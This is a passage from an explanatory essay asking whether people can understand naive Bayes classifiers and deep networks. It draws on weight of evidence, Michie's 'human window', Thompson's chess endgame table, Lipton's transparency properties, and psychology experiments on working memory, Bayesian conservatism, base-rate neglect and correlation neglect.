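# Can people understand deep learning and naive Bayes systems? Human and machine computation compared

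## The two systems and the people who work with them

Naive Bayes classifiers and deep networks are computer programs that use past examples to sort things into categories. A naive Bayes classifier treats each property of an item as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up. A deep network passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic; today's image recognition programs and chatbots are deep networks. Developers, physicians, judges, loan officers and the people whose cases they decide all have to interpret the output of these programs. How well they can do this depends partly on how the program computes and partly on how people reason.

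A classifier assigns an item to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, attribute a disputed essay to one of two authors, or assign an X-ray to one of several diagnoses. A feature is any property of the item that the program uses, such as the presence of the word "awful" or the brightness of one pixel. People can write the sorting rules by hand, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, part of their textbook on language processing, that such rules can break when the data change, and that for some tasks people are not good at thinking them up.

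Developers therefore usually let a program set its own numbers from examples. During training, the program adjusts its stored numbers to fit items that people have already labelled. During inference, it applies those numbers to a new item. A person can know a good deal about one stage and little about the other. For example, a developer may know every detail of how she trained a system but be unable to say why it turned down a particular applicant.

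### Bayes' rule, odds and bits

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class once one has seen a feature. In words: take the probability of the class beforehand (the prior), multiply it by the probability that a member of the class has the feature (the likelihood), and divide by the probability of meeting the feature at all. With two classes, odds make this easier. The odds of spam are the probability that an email is spam divided by the probability that it is not, and the rule becomes

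posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the feature in spam ÷ probability of the feature in other mail)

where "posterior" means after seeing the feature. Suppose that one email in five is spam, so that the prior odds are 1 to 4, and that an email is eight times as likely to contain the word "pharmaceutical" if it is spam. An email with that word then has odds of 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of two thirds.

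Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are −2 bits and the word contributes +3, so the total is +1 bit, or odds of 2 to 1, as before. Jurafsky and Martin use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. The word's contribution is called its weight of evidence. The weight is positive if the feature favours the class, negative if it counts against it, and zero if the feature is equally common in both classes. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credits the statistician I. J. Good with popularising it. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recounts that Good also showed it to be the only measure, up to a constant, that meets a short list of reasonable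 requirements, including that the weights of successive pieces of evidence should add up.

The weights do always add up, but in the general formula that *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* gives, the weight of each feature after the first has to be calculated given all the features before it. If "Hong" is four times as common in spam as in other mail, its weight is 2 bits. "Kong", coming after it, adds almost nothing, because the two words nearly always appear together in both kinds of mail.

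Two features are conditionally independent, given the class, if someone who already knows the class learns nothing about one feature from seeing the other. The words "Hong" and "Kong" are clearly not conditionally independent. Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that every pair of features is. This assumption means that a program needs far fewer probabilities. Twenty words, each either present or absent, can occur in more than a million combinations, and without some simplification the program would need a separate probability for every combination in every class. Under the assumption, each feature has one fixed weight, whatever else the email contains.

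A trained naive Bayes classifier stores only a prior for each class and a table with one conditional probability for each feature in each class. These numbers come from counting. Jurafsky and Martin train a small example on five one-line film reviews, three negative and two positive, which contain 20 different words. The table has 40 entries, so with the two priors the classifier consists of 42 numbers. Anyone can check an entry against the reviews, allowing for a small correction that keeps any probability from being zero. Larger classifiers have the same structure. Jurafsky and Martin mention a published list of 6,885 words marked as positive or negative, and a two-class table with a row for each word would need 13,770 numbers.

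### Units, layers and learned weights

The building block of a deep network is the unit. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. That function is the nonlinearity, and the result is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, work through a unit with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 the total is 0.87, and a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 turns this into 0.70. Another popular nonlinearity is simpler still: leave positive totals alone and replace negative ones with zero. (A weight in this sense is only a multiplier inside one unit, and has no direct connection with the weight of evidence.)

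A layer is a set of units that work side by side, typically on the same inputs. Their activations are the inputs to the next layer, and a network is deep if it has many layers. Without the nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

The standard illustration is the XOR function, whose value is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit can compute it. Jurafsky and Martin show a network of three units that can. One unit in the middle layer adds the two inputs. The other adds them and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0. The output unit takes the first result and subtracts twice the second. Inputs of 0 and 1 give 1 and 0 in the middle layer, so the output is 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 and 1, so the output is 0.

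Naive Bayes cannot do this either. If all four pairs of inputs are equally common, each input is 1 in half the cases of either class, so each has a weight of evidence of 0 bits. All the evidence is in the combination of the two inputs, which naive Bayes ignores because it assumes the inputs are independent.

The XOR network has nine stored numbers, and a patient reader can follow it, so layers and nonlinearities alone do not put a network beyond human understanding. People chose those nine numbers by hand, but in a working network, training sets the weights. The program compares its output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting weights are not counts of anything. The middle layers also form features that no developer specified, whereas in naive Bayes a person chooses features, such as words, beforehand.

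An image network is a deep network that takes pixel values as input and outputs probabilities for labels, such as "benign" and "malignant". *Introduction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, these are tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a high probability and "of" a low one. To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. Predicting the next word can be seen as classification with a class for every word in the vocabulary, so a chatbot and a spam filter are more alike than they seem.

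The two systems differ greatly in size. Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters (weights and biases together) trained on over 15 trillion tokens. They say the largest models have many trillions of parameters. A person reading one number a second would finish the table of 13,770 probabilities in under four hours, but would need nearly 13,000 years to read the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

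The main obstacle to understanding a network is probably that its parameters lack meaningful names, not that there are so many of them. Each entry in the naive Bayes table is named for what it measures, such as the probability of "awful" in negative reviews. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed in *Deep Learning* (2018) that developers can identify a network's parameters only by their position, such as a node in a particular layer. A naive Bayes table with a billion rows would be tedious to read, but a person could still look up a word in it.

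### Who has to understand

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles, including the system's creators and auditors. Three groups matter most for explaining, anticipating and trusting decisions: developers, professionals who use the output, and the people the decisions are about.

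Developers want to make the system more accurate, less biased or safer, and they use explanations to find its faults. They need to anticipate how the program will handle data unlike the training examples, and to decide whether they trust it enough to release it. Tomsett and colleagues think that developers benefit both from explanations of single outputs and from seeing the system's internal workings.

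The professional may be a physician, a judge, a loan officer or an operator in a chemical plant. She usually has information about the case that the program lacks. So she needs reasons for the output that she can compare with her own knowledge, some idea of when the output tends to be wrong, and grounds for following or overriding it in that case. The importance of each depends on the job. A plant operator with an alarm sounding has little time for explanations, so it helps him more to know in advance which conditions set off false alarms.

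The decision-maker is not always easy to identify. In the loan example from Tomsett and colleagues, the employee at the counter uses the system but only passes on the result, because senior staff have already decided what follows from each score. In the medical example, Tomsett and colleagues call the matter debatable and list both the patient and the medical staff as decision-makers. The physician acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient has the final say on whether to have it.

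People affected by a system's decision want to know why it was made, sometimes out of curiosity but more often so they can act on it. A defendant refused bail may want to argue that the decision was discriminatory. A loan applicant may want to know what would lower her risk score, which means predicting how the system would respond if, for example, she paid off a credit card. The lender may fear that an applicant who understands the system well will game it, and so may be least willing to give the explanation that would help her most.

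These groups are convenient but loose. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied practitioners in industry and sorted them instead into builders, breakers and consumers of models. They found that these people negotiate with one another over what counts as interpretable, and that their tasks change between planning, building and using a model. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Harini Suresh and colleagues object that such schemes conflate what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor with no training in machine learning might want the same detail about single cases as a developer.

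### "Transparent" and "black box"

The two systems have opposite reputations for interpretability. *Text Classification and Naive Bayes*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, recommends naive Bayes to students as relatively easy to interpret because they can do the computation by hand, and adds that such intuitions are much harder to develop for huge neural models. *AI and Holistic Review* (2019), a study of college admissions, says this ease of interpretation would allow people without a computing background to understand how the model behaves. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that deep networks are generally regarded as black boxes because of their nested non-linear structure.

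I would not accept either label on the basis of a mathematical argument alone. A person can do the sum by hand for a three-word review, but that does not show that anybody can do it for a three-page letter, or that a physician who reads the whole table will notice when two symptoms on her patient's chart count the same underlying fact twice. A developer who has the network's weights can inspect every one of them, and each step is multiplication, addition and a simple function. We still lack an account of what the numbers mean together, though researchers have made some progress on that since 2019.

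A more hopeful argument for naive Bayes is that it computes in log odds, a unit that suits the human mind. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* cites an 1885 experiment in which people's confidence was proportional to log odds, and a 1966 experiment in which people were less biased when they answered in log odds than on a linear scale. But these experiments concern the scale on which people express a judgement. They don't show whether people can follow a sum of several hundred terms, or would ever do one themselves.

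Practical advice already depends on whether people can understand these systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people in fields such as medicine and criminal justice should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. This would help a judge or a defendant only if the model is interpretable to them as well as to the statistician who chose it.

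## What it means to understand a computation

A program can be completely correct and still baffle the people who have to deal with it. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, liked to illustrate this with a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought to a conference in Toronto in 1977. The program played only one ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every starting position, and chess masters can usually do so against any human opponent.

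Thompson had given the program a table of moves rather than a strategy. To make the table, he had a computer work backwards through all the possible positions, about four million, and store the best move for each. To play, the program looked up the position on the board and made the move listed. When it had the rook, this was always the move that put off defeat for longest.

Michie and Johnston (1984) recount in *The Creative Computer* that Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to show how to win with the queen. They tried many times and failed, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn to keep the rook close to its king, which can protect it, but the program repeatedly separated the two. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind this defence, but Thompson could not tell them, because the table contained four million moves and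 no goals, threats or plans from which to construct an answer.

### The human window

Michie distinguished two things people might mean when they say they can follow a program. A program is human-intelligible if a person can understand the reasons for what it does, whether or not she could carry it out. It is human-executable if a person could carry it out in reasonable time without a computer. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino apply both terms to the ending that Thompson chose.

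A program can be human-intelligible without being human-executable. Suppose a chess program contains only the rules of the game and the principle that whatever is good for one player is bad for the other, and it finds a move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. A person can easily check this program for errors, and she knows the sort of reason behind each move, which is that every alternative leads to a worse result against best play. But she cannot run it herself. If each side had ten legal moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead for each side would mean following a million lines of play, and most positions in this ending are much further than that from the finish.

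Thompson's table is human-executable but not human-intelligible. Van Emden and Vellino imagine it printed like a telephone directory. A person could find any position in about 22 steps by opening the directory in the middle and repeatedly halving the part that remained. She would then know the best move but not why it was best, and the move might even look wrong to a chess master.

Other programs for the same ending lie between these extremes. Some replace the individual positions with rules that each prescribe a move for a class of positions. Others divide the ending into stages. Their rules select a goal for the current position, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and a short search finds a way to reach it. A person can understand such a goal and carry out the search. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that are both human-intelligible and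 human-executable.

To "grasp its reasons" can mean to understand a program or to understand one of its answers. A developer may be content to understand the program, but a loan applicant who has been refused wants to understand the decision. Van Emden and Vellino count the full search as intelligible because a person can understand the program. Michie and Johnston consider someone who wants to know why the program made a particular move. The complete answer is the whole tree of continuations, which could have a hundred million branching points, too many for anyone to take in. They compare this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes and the operators lost track of what was happening. Michie and Johnston therefore define the human window as the narrow band in which a program needs about as much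 memory and processing as a person has.

A program written as a set of rules can still fall outside the window. Shapiro notes in his thesis that earlier programs for learning rules from examples had produced rules that were opaque to their users. With a more structured method and examples supplied by an expert, he obtained rules that people could understand and that classified chess endgame positions correctly. So the window contains programs for at least some parts of chess. Michie thought that researchers had to find out separately for each task, such as recognising a face, whether the window contains a program for it.

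Staying inside the window also conflicts with other aims. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, lists the usual aims of machine learning as information that is more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver, and treats intelligibility to the user as a further aim. Michie and Johnston accept that designers will have to give up some performance for intelligibility, which they think is reasonable because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. In the chess ending the loss is mild, since all the programs can play perfectly and differ only in the time and memory they need. In medicine the loss might be accuracy. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that building doctors' trust through transparent models might clash with the longer-term goal of improving health care.

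Michie and Johnston insist on intelligibility only for problems so hard that people and machines have to solve them together, and for problems on which lives or the economy depend. If a program schedules jobs better than a project director could, they see little reason for the director to examine how it works.

### The rolling mill at IJmuiden

Michie studied chess endings because he wanted a small-scale way to study a problem he had seen in industry. In a hot-strip mill, a slab of hot steel passes through successive sets of rollers, each of which makes it thinner. The strip lengthens as it thins, so each set has to run faster than the one before, and an error in the speeds can stop the whole line, which is extremely expensive. In 1975 the Dutch company Hoogovens installed a highly automated hot-strip mill at IJmuiden. A computer controlled the line, while human operators supervised it and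 could override the computer.

According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not understand how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was controlling the line more accurately than they could. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to intervene when they should have.

The second half of this story, in which the operators stood back, has better support than the first. Van Emden and Vellino, by their own account, roughly retell a *New Scientist* article. Michie and Johnston quote the magazine directly, and their quotation includes only the second half. The operators became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control pulpits empty, and they stepped in only when things were very clearly going wrong. Productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls.

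The unintelligible program was only part of the cause. The new design also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see the material they were working on. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the whole design of the interface between operator and machine. They recommended closer contact with the process, and displays that would help the operators understand the computer's decisions, not just the state of the line.

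The operators needed to know whether a surprising change in roller speed was a clever correction or the start of a breakdown. To tell, they had to understand some of the computer's reasons, but they needed much less than a full account of its calculations. Nobody expected them to calculate roller speeds in their heads, and being able to carry out the program by hand would not have helped while the strip was moving.

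### Transparent in what respect, and to whom?

Lipton divides transparency into three properties. A model has simulatability if a person can contemplate the whole model at once, meaning that they could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He thinks most people could do this for a linear model (one that adds up weighted features) with 20 parameters, but that few would claim anyone could contemplate a thousand parameters at once. A model has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton said deep networks lacked this property because their training methods worked well in practice but came with no such guarantee.

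Simulatability sounds like another name for being human-executable, but Thompson's table pulls the two halves of Lipton's definition apart. Anyone can step through a look-up in a few minutes, and nobody can contemplate four million entries at once. (Experimenters often use "simulatable" more loosely, for any model whose output a person can work out or predict for a new input.)

A decomposable program can also be unintelligible to people. Each entry in Thompson's table has a plain meaning, which is to play a particular move in a particular position. Berliner and Day could have read any entry, but they were looking for the ideas that connected the moves, and no single entry contains those. Knowing how Thompson built the table would not have helped them much either. Michie and Johnston imagine a chemist who identifies an unknown compound by consulting a giant table of answers, and who asks how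 the answer got there. They say that even an exact account of how someone compiled the table would help him understand little more. Thompson's table largely meets Lipton's conditions, yet it is Michie's main example of a program that people cannot understand.

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes three reasons classifiers can be opaque to the people they affect. The first is secrecy, when a company or government deliberately withholds how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between machine learning programs, which calculate over very many features at once, and the demands of human-scale reasoning. Publishing the program would address secrecy, and education would address illiteracy, but neither would remove the mismatch. Burrell's examples include a neural network that reads handwritten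 digits and a spam filter that gives each word a weight, much as naive Bayes does.

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, a paper on scientific simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the parts that matter for knowing what the process does and whether to accept its result. The process is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she could never know them all.

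These definitions can classify the same program differently. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding up five numbers and keeps the numbers secret. The program is well inside the human window and has simulatability and decomposability, because Michie and Lipton both ask what a person could do with the program in front of her. But it is epistemically opaque to the applicant in Humphreys' sense, and Burrell would class it as a case of secrecy. If the bank publishes and explains the five numbers, the program stays the same but is no longer opaque to applicants who can add.

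The full-search chess program is harder to classify because Humphreys' definition does not specify which elements of a computation are relevant. The program's author knows all the rules it follows, so it is not opaque to him if the rules are the relevant elements. But if every line of play counts as a relevant element, the program is essentially opaque to every human being. Two people with different jobs could reasonably disagree about which elements are relevant.

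### Counting the steps

"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton points out that people can only disagree about it by a couple of orders of magnitude. Someone who needs four seconds for an addition can do fifteen in a minute. A billion multiplications, at one a second without a break, would take her about 32 years, which is nearly 17 million times as long. One could argue over whether an hour is reasonable, but hardly over 32 years. A language model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it produces, so working out a single token of Llama 3.1 405B by hand would take as long as reading through all its parameters. (These figures allow the person as much paper as she likes. Without it, the limits of working memory would stop her much sooner.)

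A naive Bayes classifier with a vocabulary of 50,000 words is a less obvious case, because whether it is human-executable depends on the text it is given to classify. If its developer works out the weights of evidence beforehand, it consists of 50,000 weights and a prior, which is far too much to contemplate at once. But an email of fifteen words involves only fifteen of the weights. If a person needs 20 seconds to find each word in an alphabetical list and four seconds to add its weight to the total, she has the answer in six minutes. A report of 3,000 words would take her 20 hours.

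Whether a person can carry out a calculation also depends on how the developer arranges it. Some versions of naive Bayes count the absence of a word as evidence too. Adding a number for each of the 50,000 words would take a person more than two days per email. But the developer can calculate the total for an empty email once and list how much each word's presence changes it. The person then has only fifteen corrections to add. Both procedures give the same answer, but only the second is human-executable. Thompson made the same kind of trade on a far larger scale when he did all the calculation in advance and stored the results.

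A person can carry out the sum without being able to say what decided the result. If three words supply 8 of the 9 bits in favour of spam, she can name them and judge whether they are good reasons. But if 3,000 words each contribute a few hundredths of a bit, she can check every step and still tell the sender only that the words, on the whole, favoured spam.

A weight can mislead even when its label is clear. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The likely reason is that vulnerable people are more often vaccinated. A naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no features calculates each weight separately, so adding age would not change the weight for vaccination, even if that weight were misleading.

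The three-unit XOR network is inside the human window. A person can run it in under a minute, with at most six multiplications and six additions, and can say what it does. It counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are on.

The network's individual numbers are less helpful. Suppose someone multiplies the weights of the first middle unit by 4 and divides the weight that the output unit gives to it by 4. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same. But the network now contains a weight of 0.25 that corresponds to nothing in the XOR problem, and a reader can't interpret it by itself. She has to describe what the units do together. That is easy with three units, but finding such a description is most of the difficulty in a large network.

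Lipton concludes that large linear models may be just as opaque as deep networks in terms of simulatability. This is right if a person has to take in the whole model, but much less convincing for a single answer, because classifying a short email takes only fifteen entries, while an ordinary deep network uses a large share of its weights for every input.

### Higher levels of description

Following the steps may be the wrong test of understanding. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The implementational level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. A shopkeeper understands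 it if she knows that it adds up prices and why addition is the right operation for a bill. She doesn't need to know whether it works in decimal or binary, or whether it contains gears or transistors.

Carlos Zednik (2021) applies Marr's scheme to machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. In his view, the right level depends on the question being asked about a system. Questions about what the system does, and why that is appropriate, belong to the computational level. Questions about how it does it belong to the algorithmic level, and questions about where in the system something happens belong to the implementational level. A list of multiplications would not help a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

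People already rely on this kind of understanding with each other. Lipton remarks that humans have none of his three forms of transparency. A nurse cannot trace the calculations in a surgeon's brain, but she may have an excellent idea of what the surgeon is trying to do and what he will ask for next.

The objection refutes the view that understanding a system always means being able to execute it. But a high-level description is not always useful. Thompson's table can be described perfectly at the computational level as giving the side with the rook the move that postpones defeat longest. Thompson could have told Berliner and Day this, and they would still have lacked what they wanted. The operators at IJmuiden presumably knew that the computer was meant to produce thin sheet without stopping the line. In both cases, people needed a description between the overall goal and the individual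 steps, at the level of "first drive the king to the edge".

How much explanation people need depends on what they already believe. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a grandmaster who may consult a strong chess program during a game. If he is about to blunder, the program only has to show him the opponent's best reply for him to see the mistake. If he has a reasonably good move in mind and the program finds a stronger one, seeing that move probably won't persuade him. He would need reasons, which the program could supply if it worked within the human window.

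Michie and Johnston doubt that designers can add such reasons afterwards. Putting a friendly front end on an unsuitable program, they write, is like handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower. They want designers to build programs around concepts people already have. Van Emden and Vellino are more hopeful about the chess table. They think machine learning could search it for features shared by positions with the same best move, and so turn it into a smaller set of rules. People still disagree about whether anyone can do the equivalent for a large network or whether it is impossible in principle.

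Explaining a system at a higher level still requires somebody to check the description against the system. This is easy for a cash register, because engineers designed it to add and can test whether it does. Nobody designs the procedure inside a trained model in that way. Its developers know what they trained it to do, but that is only a guide to how it will respond to cases unlike the training examples.

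A true description of a model can still mislead someone who uses the model for a new purpose. Lipton cites a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a patient's probability of dying from pneumonia. It gave lower risks to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them died. "It predicts the risk of death from pneumonia" is a fair description of the model at the computational level. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthma patients less of the care that had kept their risk low.

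## How people weigh evidence and sort things into kinds

Michie and Johnston defined the human window by how much memory and processing a person has, which psychologists have tried to measure. Psychologists have also given people problems that Bayes' rule can solve and checked their answers against the rule's, so we can compare human reasoning with naive Bayes in some detail.

### Items and interactions

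Working memory is the small store that holds information while a person uses it, such as a phone number she has just heard and is about to dial. The classic estimate of its capacity was seven items, give or take two. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* notes that the psychologist Nelson Cowan later summarised evidence for a lower limit of four, give or take one, when people get as little help as possible from long-term memory and grouping. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items.

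A meaningful item, or chunk, can contain several smaller items. Someone who knows the abbreviations BBC, NHS and VAT can hold nine letters as three chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people could not silently rehearse a list of words. They remembered about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair they had already learned. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* points out that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit on working memory.

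A person can still add up fifteen weights of evidence on paper despite this limit, since she needs only the running total and the next weight. The limit is more of a problem afterwards, if she wants to consider all fifteen reasons together and judge whether they make sense.

People have a different difficulty with variables that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. If a drug lowers blood pressure in women but not in men, two variables interact, the drug and the patient's sex. If the difference between the sexes appears only after the age of sixty, three variables interact. Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. The problems were hard to break into smaller ones because people had to consider all the variables together. People were significantly slower and less accurate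 with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. They had the graphs in front of them, so forgetting the data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

People also became less confident, according to an announcement by the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The university warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave something out, and make the wrong decision. The danger is greatest under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances.

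A person can follow a naive Bayes sum one feature at a time, because each feature's weight stays the same whatever the other features are. In a deep network, the effect of one input can depend on hundreds of others. Halford's graphs are very different from a neural network, but if the same limit applies, a description that people can understand would have to break the network's workings into parts with no more than about four interacting variables each.

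### Red and blue chips

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues tested whether people revise their opinions as Bayes' rule requires. One task uses two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

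The coin toss makes the prior odds even, or 0 bits. A red chip is 70/30 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, so its weight of evidence is about +1.22 bits, and a blue chip's weight is −1.22 bits. The total is

8 × 1.22 − 4 × 1.22 = 4.9 bits

which is odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. This is a naive Bayes calculation with twelve features. The independence assumption is true here, because the experimenter puts each chip back.

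People typically give a much lower figure. Someone who says 75%, for instance, is giving odds of 3 to 1, or 1.6 bits, which is about a third of the evidence she has. People revise their opinions in the right direction but by too little, which psychologists call conservatism. Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* reports that changes of opinion are very orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule gives.

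*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on what affects how far people's judgments depart from Bayes' rule. The error did not change with the prior probabilities or the amount of data, but it was smaller when each piece of data was less informative.

The correct answer is also hard to believe. Each blue chip cancels one red chip, so only the surplus of four red chips counts. Four red chips and no blue would give the same 97%, and so would 104 red and 100 blue. A person who goes by the proportion of red would see that last sample as nearly a tie.

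Psychologists have proposed two main explanations of conservatism. People may underrate the evidence from a single chip, or they may judge each chip correctly but combine the judgements badly. A computer that combined the judgements would help only in the second case. Some researchers suspected that conservatism was a product of the laboratory. Evidence in ordinary life often repeats earlier evidence, so giving each new item less than its full weight could be sensible there.

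### The mammogram problem

According to *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), opinion changed in the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded that people were not Bayesians at all, not even conservative ones. Their followers focused on base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is.

In the standard example, 1% of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have breast cancer?

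The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99, or −6.63 bits. A positive result is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely with cancer as without, which adds 3.06 bits. The total is −3.57 bits, or a probability of 7.8%. The positive result is good evidence of cancer, but not nearly enough to outweigh the rarity of the disease. In a study by David Eddy, 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%. They may have confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result.

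Gigerenzer and Hoffrage restated the problem in what psychologists now call natural frequencies, the counts a physician would get by keeping track of her patients. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive mammograms have cancer, which is the same 7.8%.

Sixty students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked on this problem and fourteen others. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. By that standard, 16% of answers passed when the problems used percentages and 46% passed when they used natural frequencies. When the problems gave only the two numbers a student needed, the figures rose to 28% and 50%.

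The wrong answers often came from recognisable methods. Some students copied the 80%, and others subtracted the 9.6% from it. Others multiplied the 1% by the 80% and stopped there, which gives the share of all women who have both cancer and a positive result. For a similar problem, one participant invented a correct method that applies Bayes' rule to lengths. He drew a beam, marked off a length at one end for the base rate, cut the right proportion from each part, and compared the two pieces.

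Natural frequencies are easier because the counts already contain the base rate: the 8 comes from a group of 10 and the 95 from a group of 990. Percentages leave out the sizes of the groups, so the reader has to multiply by the base rate to account for them. Rewriting "a probability of 1%" as "1% of women" doesn't change this calculation, and in a further experiment with fifteen students it did not increase the number of Bayesian answers.

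Physicians show the effect too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 8% of physicians came close to the right answer to the mammogram problem when they read percentages, and 46% when they read frequencies. Researchers broadly agree that natural frequencies help, but disagree about why. Even with frequencies, about half of the answers were wrong, although there was only one test result to interpret.

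A naive Bayes table contains the kind of conditional percentages that people handle badly. The program calculated them from counts, so its developer could show a physician the counts instead. The difficulty is not in reading the entries, since most of the physicians who went wrong presumably knew what "80%" meant.

### Evidence that overlaps

In both of these problems, people don't have to judge whether pieces of evidence are independent. In real categories, features often go together, and a learner has to decide how to treat them. Jarecki, Meder and Nelson (2018), in *Naïve and Robust*, explain why it may be reasonable to start by assuming class-conditional independence, as naive Bayes does. Suppose a mushroom picker has learned that poisonous mushrooms often have red caps and often have a ring on the stem. If she treats the two features as independent, she can judge a mushroom with both,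 even if she has never seen that combination.

To test whether people do this, Jarecki and colleagues designed a learning model that starts with some degree of belief in independence and revises it from examples. In two experiments, a version with a very strong initial belief best accounted for most participants' decisions. People seem to start out as something like naive Bayes classifiers but, unlike the classifier, they can learn that the independence assumption is false. Another experiment on the same question had mixed results, though people clearly adapted to the structure of the categories.

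Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. In 1991, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a model of how people predict an object's unseen features. The model assumed that features are independent within a category, and it fitted people's predictions badly. Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) point out that the experiments testing it all used tasks in which this assumption was false, so they did not test what people do when it is true. Naive Bayes is still an incomplete model of people. Frey and Fisher, in *Naive Bayesian Accounts of Base Rate Effects in Human Categorization*, found that it accounts for only some of the ways people seem to ignore base rates when they sort things into categories.

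People can also go wrong when they know exactly how the evidence overlaps. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, for accurately guessing how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each supplied an unbiased estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. Participants who saw these four numbers gave a median answer of 8.

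Other participants saw the first estimate, 12, and three reports that each averaged the 12 with one of the other estimates, giving 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These numbers contain the same information as the original estimates, because a reader can work backwards from each average. For example, if 12 and another estimate average 10.5, the other estimate is 9. Simply averaging the four reported numbers gives 9.88, but this puts 62.5% of the weight on the first computer's estimate when it should get 25%. The median answer was 9.1.

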